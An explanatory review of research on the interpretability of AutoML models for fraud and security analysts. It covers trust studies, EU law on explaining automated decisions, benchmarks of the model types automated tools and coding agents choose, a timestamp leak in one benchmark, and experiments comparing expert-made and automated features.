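Research on trust in AutoML has mostly involved people who build models rather than those who act on the results. Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, began by asking four computer-science graduate students to think aloud while they used four commercial tools. All four students said they did not understand the tools' processes. One said feature engineering was important but the tool did not show how it worked.

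In the main experiment, 20 students with some knowledge of machine learning reviewed printed results from an AutoML tool that had built four models for approving loans. Each student saw a basic packet and an expanded one, in random order. The basic packet included accuracy measures and a chart of the most important features. The expanded one added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool had engineered new features. The students rated their trust and understanding on a five-point scale and said whether they would deploy any of the models.

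| | Basic packet | Expanded packet |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Average understanding | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would put a model into use | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The students also ranked 27 cards, each naming a piece of information, by how important it was for trust. Measures of the model's performance came first, how the tool had engineered the features came 25th, and how it had tuned the model came last. Yet nine of the ten students who saw the feature-engineering diagram would have put a model into use, compared with seven of the ten who saw the data charts. The difference between the two groups is too small to mean much, but the diagram seems to have mattered more to the students' decisions than their ranking would suggest, so people may not be good at predicting which information will influence them.

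None of the 27 cards mentioned an explanation of a single prediction, which an analyst would need for a payment in the review queue. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether a team would adopt an automatically built model than of whether its analysts could work with one.

*Whither AutoML?* (2021) found similar doubts in interviews held between October 2019 and March 2020 with 16 people who used AutoML at work. Some users went back to building models by hand when the risks seemed high, because they could not see enough of what the tool was doing.

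For *AutoML in The Wild* (2023), Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 AutoML users in 2022. Most were software engineers, researchers or data scientists, and none was a security analyst. Two called AutoML a "double black box" because they could not see inside the model or follow the search that produced it. The platforms they used often reported which features mattered but gave little information about the search.

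The participants worked around this. An engineer at a finance company ran the automatically built model alongside the company's previous credit-scoring model and became suspicious if the results differed widely. Others inspected learning curves, which show how a model's errors change during training, or ran the search several times under different settings. These checks are sensible, but some require specialist knowledge of machine learning, and the comparison requires an older model that the team already trusts.

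Several participants also made their own charts for clients and executives because outsiders found the built-in ones hard to understand. One warned that telling a client why a feature had a value of 0.7 would only add to the confusion. Sun and colleagues' findings that in 2022 somebody often still had to translate the tools' own explanations give some support to Saad and colleagues' point about specialists.

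### Wanting an explanation and deciding better with it

Interviews are a good way to find out why people ignore a display. If analysts say they skip the feature chart during live work, a more accurate chart probably won't help them much. Interviews can also reveal what information the display lacks, such as a customer's past orders or a link between two alerts. Designers could hardly learn this from the model alone.

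People's statements about trust are weaker evidence that an explanation is valuable. In Drozdal and colleagues' experiment, many more students were willing to use the models when extra charts were included, although the charts did not improve the models. This might be reasonable if the charts showed that the data and the process were sound. But similar charts could also make people trust a bad model, which the experiment did not test because it did not include one.

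More worryingly, Rastogi and colleagues report that their participants would accept verdicts even from less accurate models, as long as the accompanying explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information would save time even if it was right only 60 percent of the time. This may be true when mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, but mistakes in fraud review are often costly.

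They also describe a simulated SOC in which analysts handled ten alerts with either basic explanations or ones adapted to their role. The adapted explanations cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and reduced reported mental workload by 18 percent. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82 percent of the time with adapted explanations and 64 percent with basic ones. But a model can be confident and wrong, so this closer match does not show that the analysts made better decisions.

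Watching people at work avoids some of these problems. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students took jobs as analysts in a SOC, built an AI assistant and invited their colleagues to use it for the last four months of the fieldwork. They wanted to find out whether analysts would use its recommendations to close tickets. Use on real tickets is better evidence than a stated preference, though someone still has to check whether the tickets were closed correctly.

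### What EU law gives the customer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Article 22 permits them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what such laws may authorise. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

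Whether a blocked payment falls under Article 22 depends on its consequences. Freezing someone's only bank account probably qualifies, while declining an order for shoes probably doesn't. When a decision qualifies, Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the company normally has a month to answer.

The EU Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far the result would have changed with different personal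 data.

This is close to a counterfactual explanation. If Article 22 applied to the shop's tree and its block on the $620 payment, the shop could say that it blocked the order because it was over $400 and going to a new address, and that an order of $400 or less, or one to a known address, would have gone through. An honest customer could understand that, but a fraudster could use it to place a $390 order next time. The GDPR allows national laws to restrict access to information in order to prevent crime. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the Court requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

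The same explanation would be of little use to the analyst, who can already see the amount and the address. They need to know within minutes, rather than a month, whether the customer has moved or the device has a history of disputed payments.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive separately requires banks and other payment providers to notify customers of refused payments and, where possible, give the reasons. Providers must also give reasons for blocking a card over suspected fraud, unless this would compromise security or break another law. The directive does not require them to explain how a model works.

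The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems that it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. An ordinary malware detector is also unlikely to be high-risk, because the preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 86 gives customers and others affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation. Article 14 requires that those who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly. Article 14 is probably the closest EU law comes to entitling an analyst to an explanation, but it does not cover most fraud and malware detectors.

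The GDPR may still give companies an indirect reason to help their analysts understand a score. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't count on avoiding Article 22 by having an analyst approve whatever the model suggests. Guidelines from European data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An analyst therefore needs enough information to disagree with the model, which could come from an explanation of the score, the customer's order history or a phone call.

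## Which models automated tools choose for security data

When a team accepts its AutoML tool's defaults, the tool chooses the type of model. Saad and colleagues published the models that seven tools chose for nine security datasets, and very few of them were readable.

### Five readable models out of 62

The benchmark covered eight open-source tools: Auto-ViML, TPOT, AutoKeras, H2O, AutoGluon, FLAML, MLJAR and PyCaret. Saad and colleagues ran each tool with its recommended or default settings on the same 12-core workstation and stopped any run that took more than two days. Most of the tools accept only tables, so the researchers prepared the datasets themselves.

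The paper lists eleven public datasets. Two cover network attacks, two cover malware, and five cover phishing and spam. Of the remaining two, one contains fake reviews and the other contains recordings of people's typing rhythms, which a system can use to check who is at the keyboard. The main results have only nine columns. The typing results appear separately because only H2O and PyCaret could handle that data, and the "Email-1" column probably combines two of the email collections.

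Of the 72 runs (eight tools on nine datasets), 70 finished. Eight of those used AutoKeras, which builds only neural networks and does not appear in the table of chosen models. The breakdown below covers the other 62.

| Chosen model | Results |
|---|---|
| Tree ensemble (random forest, extra trees or gradient boosting) | 40 |
| Stacked, weighted or unspecified ensemble | 13 |
| Neural network | 4 |
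| Single decision tree | 2 |
| Naive Bayes | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 1 |

Only the last three rows, with five results or 8 percent, contain models of a readable type. Naive Bayes is readable because it treats each feature separately. For each feature, it estimates how typical the value is of malicious and of harmless cases, then multiplies the estimates across features, so a reader can see what each one contributed. TPOT chose three of the five readable models, PyCaret chose two, and the other five tools chose none.

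In several cases Saad and colleagues could not identify the models inside an ensemble, even though they had run the tools themselves and had the output. An analyst who sees only the verdicts is therefore unlikely to identify them.

The count of five readable models may be too high. Saad and colleagues say they evaluated model complexity, but they report no tree depths, numbers of leaves or other measure of how readable a model was. TPOT's two decision trees could therefore be too large for a person to read.

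### What the readable models cost in accuracy

Many security datasets contain far more cases of one class than the other. Balanced accuracy accounts for this by averaging the share of bad cases caught and the share of good cases passed. The table compares each readable model with the best opaque model for the same data.

| Dataset | Readable model | Balanced accuracy | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
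| Network intrusions | Decision tree (TPOT) | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Botnet traffic | Decision tree (TPOT) | 75.5% | 100% |
| Enron email | Naive Bayes (TPOT) | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| Enron email | Naive Bayes (PyCaret) | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Fake reviews | Logistic regression (PyCaret) | 97.5% (doubtful) | 88.5% |

The tree for botnet traffic had low balanced accuracy but an ordinary accuracy of 99.8 percent, so it must have classified nearly all of the common class correctly and about half of the rare one. This weakness was not limited to readable models, since AutoGluon's random forest, H2O's gradient boosting and AutoKeras's neural network also had balanced accuracies below 79 percent on the same data.

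For network intrusions, the tree scored lowest among the eight tools' models, but only 1.4 points below the best. For the Enron email, TPOT's naive Bayes model beat every ensemble. These results are some evidence against Saad and colleagues' claim that real threats often require deep or large trees. On the two malware datasets, though, no tool chose a readable model, so the benchmark can't show how much less accurate one would have been.

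The figure for fake reviews is almost certainly wrong. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of the two classes that PyCaret's model got right. A balanced accuracy of 97.47 percent means that

$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 0.9747, \quad \text{so} \quad a + b = 1.9494$$

Neither share can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.9494. Ordinary accuracy is a weighted average of the two and therefore can't be below 94.94 percent, whatever the class balance. But Saad and colleagues report 87.50 percent for this model.

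For five of the other seven tools, the two measures differ by less than 0.1 points on this dataset, as expected when the classes are about equal in size. The true balanced accuracy is therefore probably close to 87.5 percent, and a single mistyped digit (97.47 for 87.47) would explain the conflict. In that case the logistic regression came third, one point behind FLAML's gradient boosting, rather than first by nine points. That is still a good result for a readable model.

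The suspect digit also affects which tool looks best. PyCaret has the highest average, but it did not finish the ransomware dataset, on which the tools did worst overall. On the eight datasets that both tools finished, PyCaret averages 94.2 percent and MLJAR 93.5. With the likely correction, PyCaret's average drops to 93.0, below MLJAR's. The text also contains a smaller error, attributing to MLJAR the 88.47 percent that the table lists for FLAML.

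These results may not apply to fraud detection. Saad and colleagues say they cover it, but none of the eleven datasets contains payments. Heile and colleagues found that a single decision tree came close to XGBoost on noisy credit data, so readable models might do relatively well on payments too.

### A perfect score from a timestamp

AutoGluon's result on the ransomware data shows what can go wrong when nobody inspects the model. The data, CICAndMal2017, came from Android apps. Saad and colleagues merged ten families of ransomware under one label and tested the tools on data that included malicious samples missing from the training data. They expected all the tools to struggle, and six did, with balanced accuracies between 51.4 and 78.8 percent. But AutoGluon scored 100 percent with a random forest after less than six minutes of training.

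Saad and colleagues investigated and found this chain of events:

1. One column of the data held the date and time of each network event, stored as text.
2. They had expected a tool to ignore this column as an effectively random string. AutoGluon recognised it as a date and converted it into numbers.
3. The converted timestamp separated ransomware from harmless traffic almost perfectly, so it dominated the model.
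4. The same shortcut worked on the test data, which produced the perfect score.
5. When they removed the column and ran AutoGluon again, accuracy fell to 86.94 percent. AutoGluon also switched from a random forest to a weighted ensemble.

The paper does not explain why the time of an event was so informative. The most likely reason is that the data collectors recorded the ransomware and the harmless apps at different times. A detector that had learned those dates would be useless in practice, because new traffic is always more recent than the training data and its date doesn't indicate whether it is ransomware.

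AutoGluon still converts dates by default. According to AutoGluon's *Feature Engineering*, the software tries to read each text column as dates and, if many of the values convert, replaces the column with five numerical ones: the full date and time as a single large number, the year, the month, the day and the day of the week. It does not recognise dates written only in digits, such as 20210530, but passes them to the models as ordinary numbers, so a decision tree can still split on them.

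A readable description of the first model would have exposed the problem quickly. Suppose the tool had produced a small decision tree whose top test was "recorded before July 14?". A malware analyst who knew, or asked, how the data was collected could object that the recording date is not a property of the ransomware, even without knowing how trees learn.

A user could also have found this without a white-box model. A feature-importance ranking would probably have put the timestamp far ahead of everything else, and a SHAP plot for almost any single verdict would have attributed most of the result to it. AutoGluon can produce a ranking by shuffling one feature's values at a time and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Even this could miss the problem if the user shuffled the five columns converted from the timestamp separately, because shuffling the month does little harm when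 the model can still use the full date in another column.

Testing the model on later cases than those it learned from could also have caught the shortcut, without any explanation of the model. AutoGluon 1.6 always validates this way if the user declares that the data is ordered in time. A rule based on recording dates would probably fail such a test. But the user has to choose this option, and a team without a machine-learning specialist may well not know that it exists or that their data needs it.

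Saad and colleagues noticed the shortcut because a perfect score looked implausible beside the other tools' results. A leak that raised the score from 87 to 92 percent would have been much easier to miss, and a team using only one tool would have had nothing to compare it with. The corrected score is still eight points above the runner-up's, and Saad and colleagues do not report which features the new ensemble relies on.

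### How often Auto-WEKA chose a white box

In an earlier study, the automated tool chose readable models more often, though partly because of how the study defined "readable". Freitas (2019), in *Automated Machine Learning for Studying the Trade-off Between Predictive Accuracy and Interpretability*, ran Auto-WEKA on 16 general datasets, including census records, credit applications and images of handwritten digits. He ran it ten times on each dataset, five times with a 5-hour limit and five with a 20-hour limit, from different random starting points.

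Over the 160 runs, Auto-WEKA chose an ensemble 78 times, a white-box model 52 times and a black box, such as a neural network, 30 times. These counts already add up to 160, but another run chose a trivial model that always predicts the most common class, so one of the counts must be too high by one. About a third of the choices were white boxes, compared with 8 percent in Saad and colleagues' benchmark.

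Freitas's white-box class is broad, however:

| White-box model | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Bayesian network, including 8 naive Bayes models | 22 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13 |
| Logistic regression | 6 |
| Decision table | 5 |
| Decision tree with logistic regressions at its leaves | 4 |
| Rule list | 1 |
| Plain decision tree | 1 |

A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new case by finding the most similar past cases and copying their labels. It can justify a verdict by showing those cases, and most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed thought this would help. But it has no rules that a manager could read to learn which frauds it will miss. With hundreds of features, it may also be hard to see why two cases count as similar. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which features depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each feature. Freitas acknowledges that such a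 network becomes harder to interpret as the number of dependencies grows.

If naive Bayes counts as readable but other Bayesian networks and nearest neighbours do not, the total falls to 25 of 160 runs, or 16 percent. That is still about twice the share in the security benchmark. The datasets, tools and algorithm versions all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that security data in particular leads tools to choose ensembles.

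Freitas also asked how much worse a white box would perform, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). For two classes, AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. For each dataset and time limit, Freitas compared the best white box that Auto-WEKA had chosen in any of the five runs with the best model that was not a white box.

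| | 5-hour runs | 20-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| White box better | 4 datasets | 7 datasets |
| White box worse by less than one point | 4 | 3 |
| White box worse by more than one point | 2 | 2 |
| No white box chosen | 6 | 4 |

Someone willing to give up one point of AUROC for a white box would thus prefer it on 8 of the 16 datasets after 5 hours and on 10 after 20 hours. These figures may understate how well white boxes can do. Auto-WEKA searched for the best model of any kind, so a white box entered the comparison only if it was the best model found in a run. On the German credit data, Auto-WEKA selected no white box in any of its ten runs, so the results don't show whether the best logistic regression was half a point behind or five.

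The choices also varied by chance. In the 20-hour runs on Dexter, a text-classification dataset, five random starting points produced five different types of model, including a logistic regression, a set of nearest neighbours and an ensemble of trees. If a team ran the tool only once, the starting point might have determined whether it got a model it could read. Running the tool several times and comparing the results would give the team a better chance of finding a readable model that performs almost as well as the best one.

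### What tools choose in 2026

On security data, current tools still mostly choose ensembles. In *Evaluation of AutoML Frameworks for IDS under Imbalanced Data Conditions*, Silva, Vilas Boas and de Figueiredo (2026) tried nine tools on NSL-KDD, a standard set of network connections labelled as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. Four tools chose gradient boosting, four chose a combination of several models, and AutoKeras built a neural network. None of the tools chose a readable model. The researchers could list the models inside the combinations. AutoGluon's, for instance, contained a neural network, a set of randomised trees and a gradient-boosting model. Silva and colleagues switched on FLAML's option to build ensembles, so not every choice resulted from default settings.

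On general datasets, tabular foundation models are replacing tree ensembles at the top of the rankings. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that every method in the top ten of TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, was either a foundation model with default settings or a highly optimised AutoML system. AutoGluon's recommended preset includes one gradient-boosting model alongside its foundation models.

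Foundation models are harder to inspect than a random forest. To score a payment, TabPFN-3.5 processes it together with the shop's labelled past payments, using 220 million parameters that its developers set in advance. Nobody can find what it has learned about the shop's frauds by inspecting the model, because that knowledge exists only in the interaction between the past payments and a large general-purpose network. The model builds no trees or rules for the shop, and TreeSHAP, which requires trees, doesn't work on such models.

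Foundation models have a less certain lead on the kind of data that security teams often have. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still perform best on large tables and when the test cases come from a later period than the training cases. Fraud and malware detectors face the second situation because attackers change their methods. But a team that chose these ensembles would still have a model it could not interpret.

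To get much faster predictions, a company can train a compact neural network or tree ensemble to imitate a foundation model. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduced software that does this for its own foundation model and keeps most of the accuracy. If the copy is a tree ensemble, TreeSHAP can at least compute exact attributions for it.

Feature engineering is becoming more elaborate too. The gradient-boosting model in AutoGluon's new preset uses automatically generated features that combine columns arithmetically, average one column within groups defined by another, or replace a category with the typical outcome for that category. Some of these, such as the average order value for a postcode, would make sense to a fraud analyst, but arithmetic combinations of unrelated columns often would not.

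### Pipelines written by language models

Some newer systems replace the fixed search with a language model that writes the pipeline's code, but the resulting pipelines use much the same models. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), researchers let a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, build a pipeline without restrictions for each of the 51 TabArena datasets. Gradient-boosted trees appeared in 45 of the final pipelines and neural networks in six. Twenty-eight pipelines blended two or more model families.

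*RelAgent* (2026) reports similar choices for data spread over several linked tables, such as a shop's customers, orders and payments. The agent writes database queries that produce the features, then picks a model to train on them. It picked CatBoost, a gradient-boosting library, for 14 of 21 classification tasks. The XGBoost models listed in the paper each had 500 trees, five to eight levels deep.

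Written code could still make part of the process easier to follow. An engineer can read the program from top to bottom, and a query that counts a customer's refunds in the past month shows exactly what that feature means. This would help with a complaint from AutoML users interviewed by Sun and colleagues, who could not see how the tool had arrived at its model. But a fraud analyst may not read code, and reading it would not explain why 500 trees gave one payment a high score.

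Language models can also assist a conventional search. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Objective AutoML Framework for Efficient Network Intrusion Detection*, Barzegar, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) gave a small language model a summary of each dataset and had it narrow the range of settings to try. A search algorithm then looked for gradient-boosting models that did well on detection performance, prediction speed and file size at once. The resulting models used as few as ten features and took up as little as 0.107 megabytes.

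Their system shows that an AutoML tool can optimize for small size as well as accuracy. A detector with ten features is also easier to explain, because it has only 45 pairs of features that might interact. But a small file size does not make a model readable. As plain text, 0.107 megabytes would fill about 35 pages describing many trees, whose outputs an analyst would have to add together.

Users who ask for a readable model have more options than before. AutoGluon's *Version 1.5.0* added the Explainable Boosting Machine, which sums separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features. AutoGluon's current model list has a section of interpretable models, with several kinds of rule sets and small trees, and the "interpretable" preset is still available. These options don't change what a user gets from the recommended presets.

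Coding agents can also produce readable models on request. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes agents that invent new types of interpretable model, but a language model judges how interpretable they are, and the stated aim is for other agents to understand them. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) showed a language model a sample of labelled cases and repeatedly asked it for the next rule in a rule set. On tabular data, the resulting rule sets were competitive with those from the best existing rule-learning methods and often better, especially when there were few training cases. The comparison covered only readable models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a security team would lose by choosing such a rule set over the boosted trees that agents write by default.

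## Automated and expert-built models compared

Saad and colleagues claim that AutoML pipelines often generate models that are harder to interpret than expert-built ones, but neither of the two papers they cite tests this. Freitas compared the kinds of model that a single automated tool chose, none of them built by an expert. Arzani, Hsieh and Chen (2021), in *Interpret-able feedback for AutoML systems*, propose a way to advise users on what data to add when a model performs poorly. Their experiments test whether this advice improves accuracy and how it compares with other ways of choosing data, but not whether the resulting models are interpretable.

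Work by Arzani and colleagues is more relevant to the claim about specialists. They argue that an AutoML tool defeats its purpose if users can only fix a poor model by hiring a data scientist or learning machine learning.

Elsewhere in their paper, Saad and colleagues write more cautiously that it is still unclear how automatically generated pipelines compare with expert-built ones, and that little research has compared them. A more relevant study, by Nigel Bosch and his collaborators, compared automated features directly with hand-made ones, using data about students. Saad and colleagues cite it only for a warning about automated feature engineering.

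### Three sets of features for the same students

Bosch (2021), in *AutoML Feature Engineering for Student Modeling Yields High Accuracy, but Limited Interpretability*, describes an entry to a 2019 competition about time management in a maths test. Competitors received a log of what each US eighth-grader did in the first part of the test. They had to predict whether the student would finish the second part without rushing any problem. Bosch had 1,232 students with known outcomes to learn from, and made features in three ways:

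- Featuretools, an automated tool, summarised linked tables, for example by counting the types of action a student took on a particular problem.
- TSFRESH, another automated tool, computed statistics from sequences of numbers, such as the seconds spent on each successive problem.
- Bosch also devised features by hand, such as how often a student gave the most popular answer.

To compare the features, Bosch trained a small decision tree on each one alone. The table gives the results for 30 minutes of log data. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

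| | Hand-made | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 990 | 2,980 | 460 |
| Average AUROC, all features | 0.512 | 0.502 | 0.530 |
| Average AUROC, selected features | 0.538 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| AUROC of the best feature | 0.657 | 0.604 | 0.629 |

TSFRESH's features were the most predictive on average. They led the hand-made features by 0.65 standard deviations across all features, and by 0.50 after Bosch removed the irrelevant and redundant ones. TSFRESH may have had an advantage because it works mainly on timing and the outcome was about time management. The two best single features were hand-made, but Bosch derived them directly from the definition of the outcome.

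Bosch's final model combined all three kinds of feature and came third in the competition, with an AUROC of 0.665. Bosch did not report a separate full model for each kind, so the results don't show how much accuracy a team would lose by using only hand-made features.

To measure readability, Bosch surveyed six researchers who had published on educational data mining and had experience of extracting features from student logs. They rated the five most predictive features of each kind, without knowing that a program had made any of them. For each plain-language definition, they rated how much effort it took to understand and how much they could infer from the feature about a student's learning. They then saw the feature's name and rated how much of the definition they could have guessed from it. These are some of the features they rated:

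| Source | Feature |
|---|---|
| Hand-made | Number of test items on which the student was not among the fastest 5 percent |
| Hand-made | Total seconds spent in the test software |
| Featuretools | Skew of the distribution of the number of events in one particular problem |
| TSFRESH | Seventh coefficient from a continuous wavelet transform, with width 20, of the seconds per problem |

The hand-made features took much less effort to understand than the automated ones and gave the researchers much more insight into learning. Feature meanings were hardest to guess from TSFRESH's names. They were almost as easy to guess from Featuretools' names as from the hand-made ones, because Featuretools' names spell out most of the calculation, but one researcher said those names took substantial effort to parse.

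Bosch had already done some of the work for them by writing the definitions from the tools' documentation and the research it cited. Wavelet features like the one in the table are common in models of seismic activity, but few education researchers would know them. Bosch worked out that the skew feature identified students who came back to the problem, and whether they spent longer on the first visit or a later one. The feature had looked meaningless at first because most students had only one event count for that problem.

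Six people are too few for precise estimates, and they rated the features and did not use them to make decisions. But they were specialists, so analysts who have never built a model would probably find the features at least as hard to understand.

Automated tools can produce readable features, but they mix them with many that are not. Featuretools, for example, produced a feature that recorded whether the student took the test on a Monday. Bosch questioned whether a model should judge a student's time management by the day of the week. Bosch could see the problem because the feature was readable, just as a malware analyst could have objected to a rule based on the recording date. The tools also reproduced two of the five best hand-made features.

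### What a fraud analyst would see

Suppose someone places six orders with the same card, at intervals of 5, 4, 6, 5 and 5 minutes. An expert's feature might be "orders from this card in the last hour", which has the value 6. A fraud analyst would understand this immediately, because thieves often test a stolen card with a quick run of orders. The analyst could also check the count against the card's order history.

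An automated tool could instead apply one of TSFRESH's standard statistics to the intervals. The second most predictive TSFRESH feature in Bosch's study was the average product of three consecutive values:

$$\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=1}^{n-2} x_i\,x_{i+1}\,x_{i+2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th interval in minutes and $n$ is the number of intervals. For this card, the result is $(120 + 120 + 150)/3 = 130$. This value might be useful to a model, since low values usually mean rapid ordering. But a card with intervals of 1, 1 and 130 minutes also scores 130, although it has had only one order in the last hour. An analyst who sees 130 can't tell which pattern produced it.

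SHAP would not solve the problem of uninterpretable features. It might correctly report that each feature added 0.2 to the score, but an analyst can investigate "six orders in the last hour" and not "an average triple product of 130". A white-box model would not solve it either, since Bosch concludes that even a single small tree or a logistic regression may be uninterpretable because of its features.

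Some security teams could meet such features without asking for them. Auto-ViML, one of the eight tools that Saad and colleagues tested, incorporates Featuretools.

### Readable features and misplaced trust

In *Can Students Understand AI Decisions Based on Variables Extracted via AutoML?*, Tang and Bosch (2024) studied how interpretable expert and automated features are to students, whose own results such models predict. The two kinds of features differed meaningfully in interpretability on two datasets. Students also found features about timing and scores easier to interpret than those about interactions such as keystrokes. The statistical method, the familiarity of the words and repeated exposure to a feature mattered relatively little.

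If this holds in security, what a feature measures may matter as much as whether an expert or an automated system made it. An analyst might understand an automatically computed average order value better than an expert's summary of mouse movements. The weak effect of repeated exposure also suggests that analysts would not learn to understand obscure features just by seeing them every day.

In *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, published the following year, Tang and Bosch tested what people do with such features. They recruited 179 US college students online and asked them to predict whether other students had passed or failed. Each participant saw five features of a student, made a prediction, and then accepted or rejected a random forest's prediction. Participants made that decision again after seeing each feature's importance, and a third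 time after seeing a SHAP chart. All features appeared in plain English, and Tang and Bosch chose models with similar accuracy, between 70 and 75 percent, for each kind of feature.

The averages below add up to 12 decisions for each kind of feature.

| Average number of decisions | Expert | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction or rejected a wrong one | 8.71 | 7.89 | 6.77 |
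| Accepted a wrong prediction | 2.41 | 2.34 | 1.81 |
| Rejected a correct prediction | 0.88 | 1.76 | 3.42 |

Participants made the right decision 73 percent of the time with expert features, 66 percent with Featuretools and 56 percent with TSFRESH. Their initial trust in the predictions, on a five-point scale, was 0.32 points lower with Featuretools than with expert features and 0.73 points lower with TSFRESH. Trust changed little during the experiment.

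The gain in accuracy came mostly from following the model more often. Tang and Bosch report that the model was wrong in 9 of the 36 rounds. If those rounds were spread evenly, each kind of feature had three wrong predictions and nine correct ones, and participants accepted them at these rates:

| Share accepted | Expert | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 90% | 80% | 62% |
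| Wrong predictions | 80% | 78% | 60% |

With either kind of automated feature, participants accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. Expert features helped a little, but participants still accepted four out of five wrong predictions. Accepting every prediction would have made them right 75 percent of the time, slightly more often than they were with expert features.

Tang and Bosch suggest that familiar features may make people overconfident that they understand the model, and so less likely to check it for errors. On a fraud team, analysts could approve more frauds because the displayed reasons sound sensible. But the risk doesn't seem specific to features made by people, since participants accepted wrong predictions almost as often with Featuretools features as with expert ones.

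The evidence about over-reliance is also limited. Twelve decisions at three stages amount to four predictions for each kind of feature, so the three wrong rounds may have been one wrong prediction judged three times, and a different example might have given a different result. Participants could earn only a $2 bonus for accuracy, far less than is at stake in fraud review.

Participants took longest to decide when predictions were based on expert features, so haste does not explain why they accepted those predictions. The median decision took 32 seconds with expert features, 25 with TSFRESH and 23 with Featuretools. Tang and Bosch had expected participants to decide faster with familiar features. Perhaps participants spent longer on expert features because they could reason about one such as a test score above the class average, but had little to say about one such as the correlation of a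 line through average mouse clicks.

### Adding automated features to an expert's

A team can use both expert-built and automatically generated features. Hur, Machaka and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Expert Feature Engineering through Automated Approaches*, tried to detect when students in a small group were interacting, using video from four mathematics classrooms. They labelled 108 ten-second clips from each classroom and used software to track up to 25 points on each person's body. Two people who had labelled clips noted what they looked for, such as gestures and lowered heads, and the researchers used these notes to make 178 features by hand. Featuretools generated another 1,523 with little effort from the researchers.

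Random forests had an average AUROC of 0.706 with only the hand-made features and 0.778 with both kinds. The real gain is probably about five points rather than seven, because one of the AUROCs was probably copied from the wrong place. In seven of the eight results behind these averages, the AUROC equals $(1+\kappa)/2$, where $\kappa$ is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the predictions agree with the labels beyond chance. For the hand-made features in the fourth classroom, $\kappa$ is 0.574, so the AUROC should be 0.787, but the paper lists 0.704, which is the kappa of the model with both kinds for the same classroom. With 0.787, the average for hand-made features rises to 0.726.

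Hur and colleagues say that the extra accuracy came with a loss of interpretability. The names Featuretools gave its features were often hard to interpret, and some features made no sense, such as percentiles of a column that recorded only whether the software had detected a body part. The researchers judged this themselves and did not ask anyone else to rate the features. They also did not train a model on automated features alone, because they expected those features to be hard to interpret.

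Many of the best hand-made features remained important in the combined models. The automated features also covered parts of the body that the important hand-made ones did not, such as the elbows in one classroom and the wrists in another. Hur and colleagues suggest that experts could use such hints to design better features. A fraud team could do the same if it had someone who could investigate the model. For example, if an automated statistic about the intervals between orders turned out to be predictive, that person could look at the cards with extreme values and then write a feature that counts recent orders.

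### Comparisons on security data

*Man versus Machine* (Purwanto, Pal and colleagues, 2021) compared automated and manually built phishing detectors, but only on predictive performance and training time. The study ran six AutoML tools on ten datasets of emails, web addresses and websites. The best automated and manual models performed about equally on eight datasets. On the other two, which had only three features each, the automated model's AUROC was 13.5 to 23.3 percent higher. The manual models were much faster to train.

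The manual models in Purwanto and colleagues' comparison required fairly little expert work. The researchers took seven standard algorithms, including logistic regression, decision trees and random forests, and let a random search choose the settings from a list. The manual and automated models used the same features, which came from earlier research on phishing. The comparison therefore measures what a more elaborate search and the combination of several models add, not what an expert can do with raw data.

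Saad and colleagues also say they compared automated models with handcrafted ones, but the clearest example in their paper concerns accuracy too. On the typing-rhythm data, the two tools that could handle the task were 72.6 and 85.1 percent accurate, while earlier handcrafted models had exceeded 95 percent.

Neither of these security studies had people compare the readability of an automated model and an expert-built one. Bosch and his collaborators did, but on student data, so applying their findings to fraud or malware analysts is an inference. It seems reasonable for the strangest features, such as wavelet coefficients, which are no more familiar in fraud review than in a classroom.

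*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for malware that generates many domain names and tries to contact its controller through them. The detector's features summarised each computer's domain lookups, for example by counting the failed ones or measuring how random the names looked. These features are fairly easy to understand, but analysts found the relevant parts of the raw logs more useful, because they had to examine the specific domains to decide whether there was an attack.

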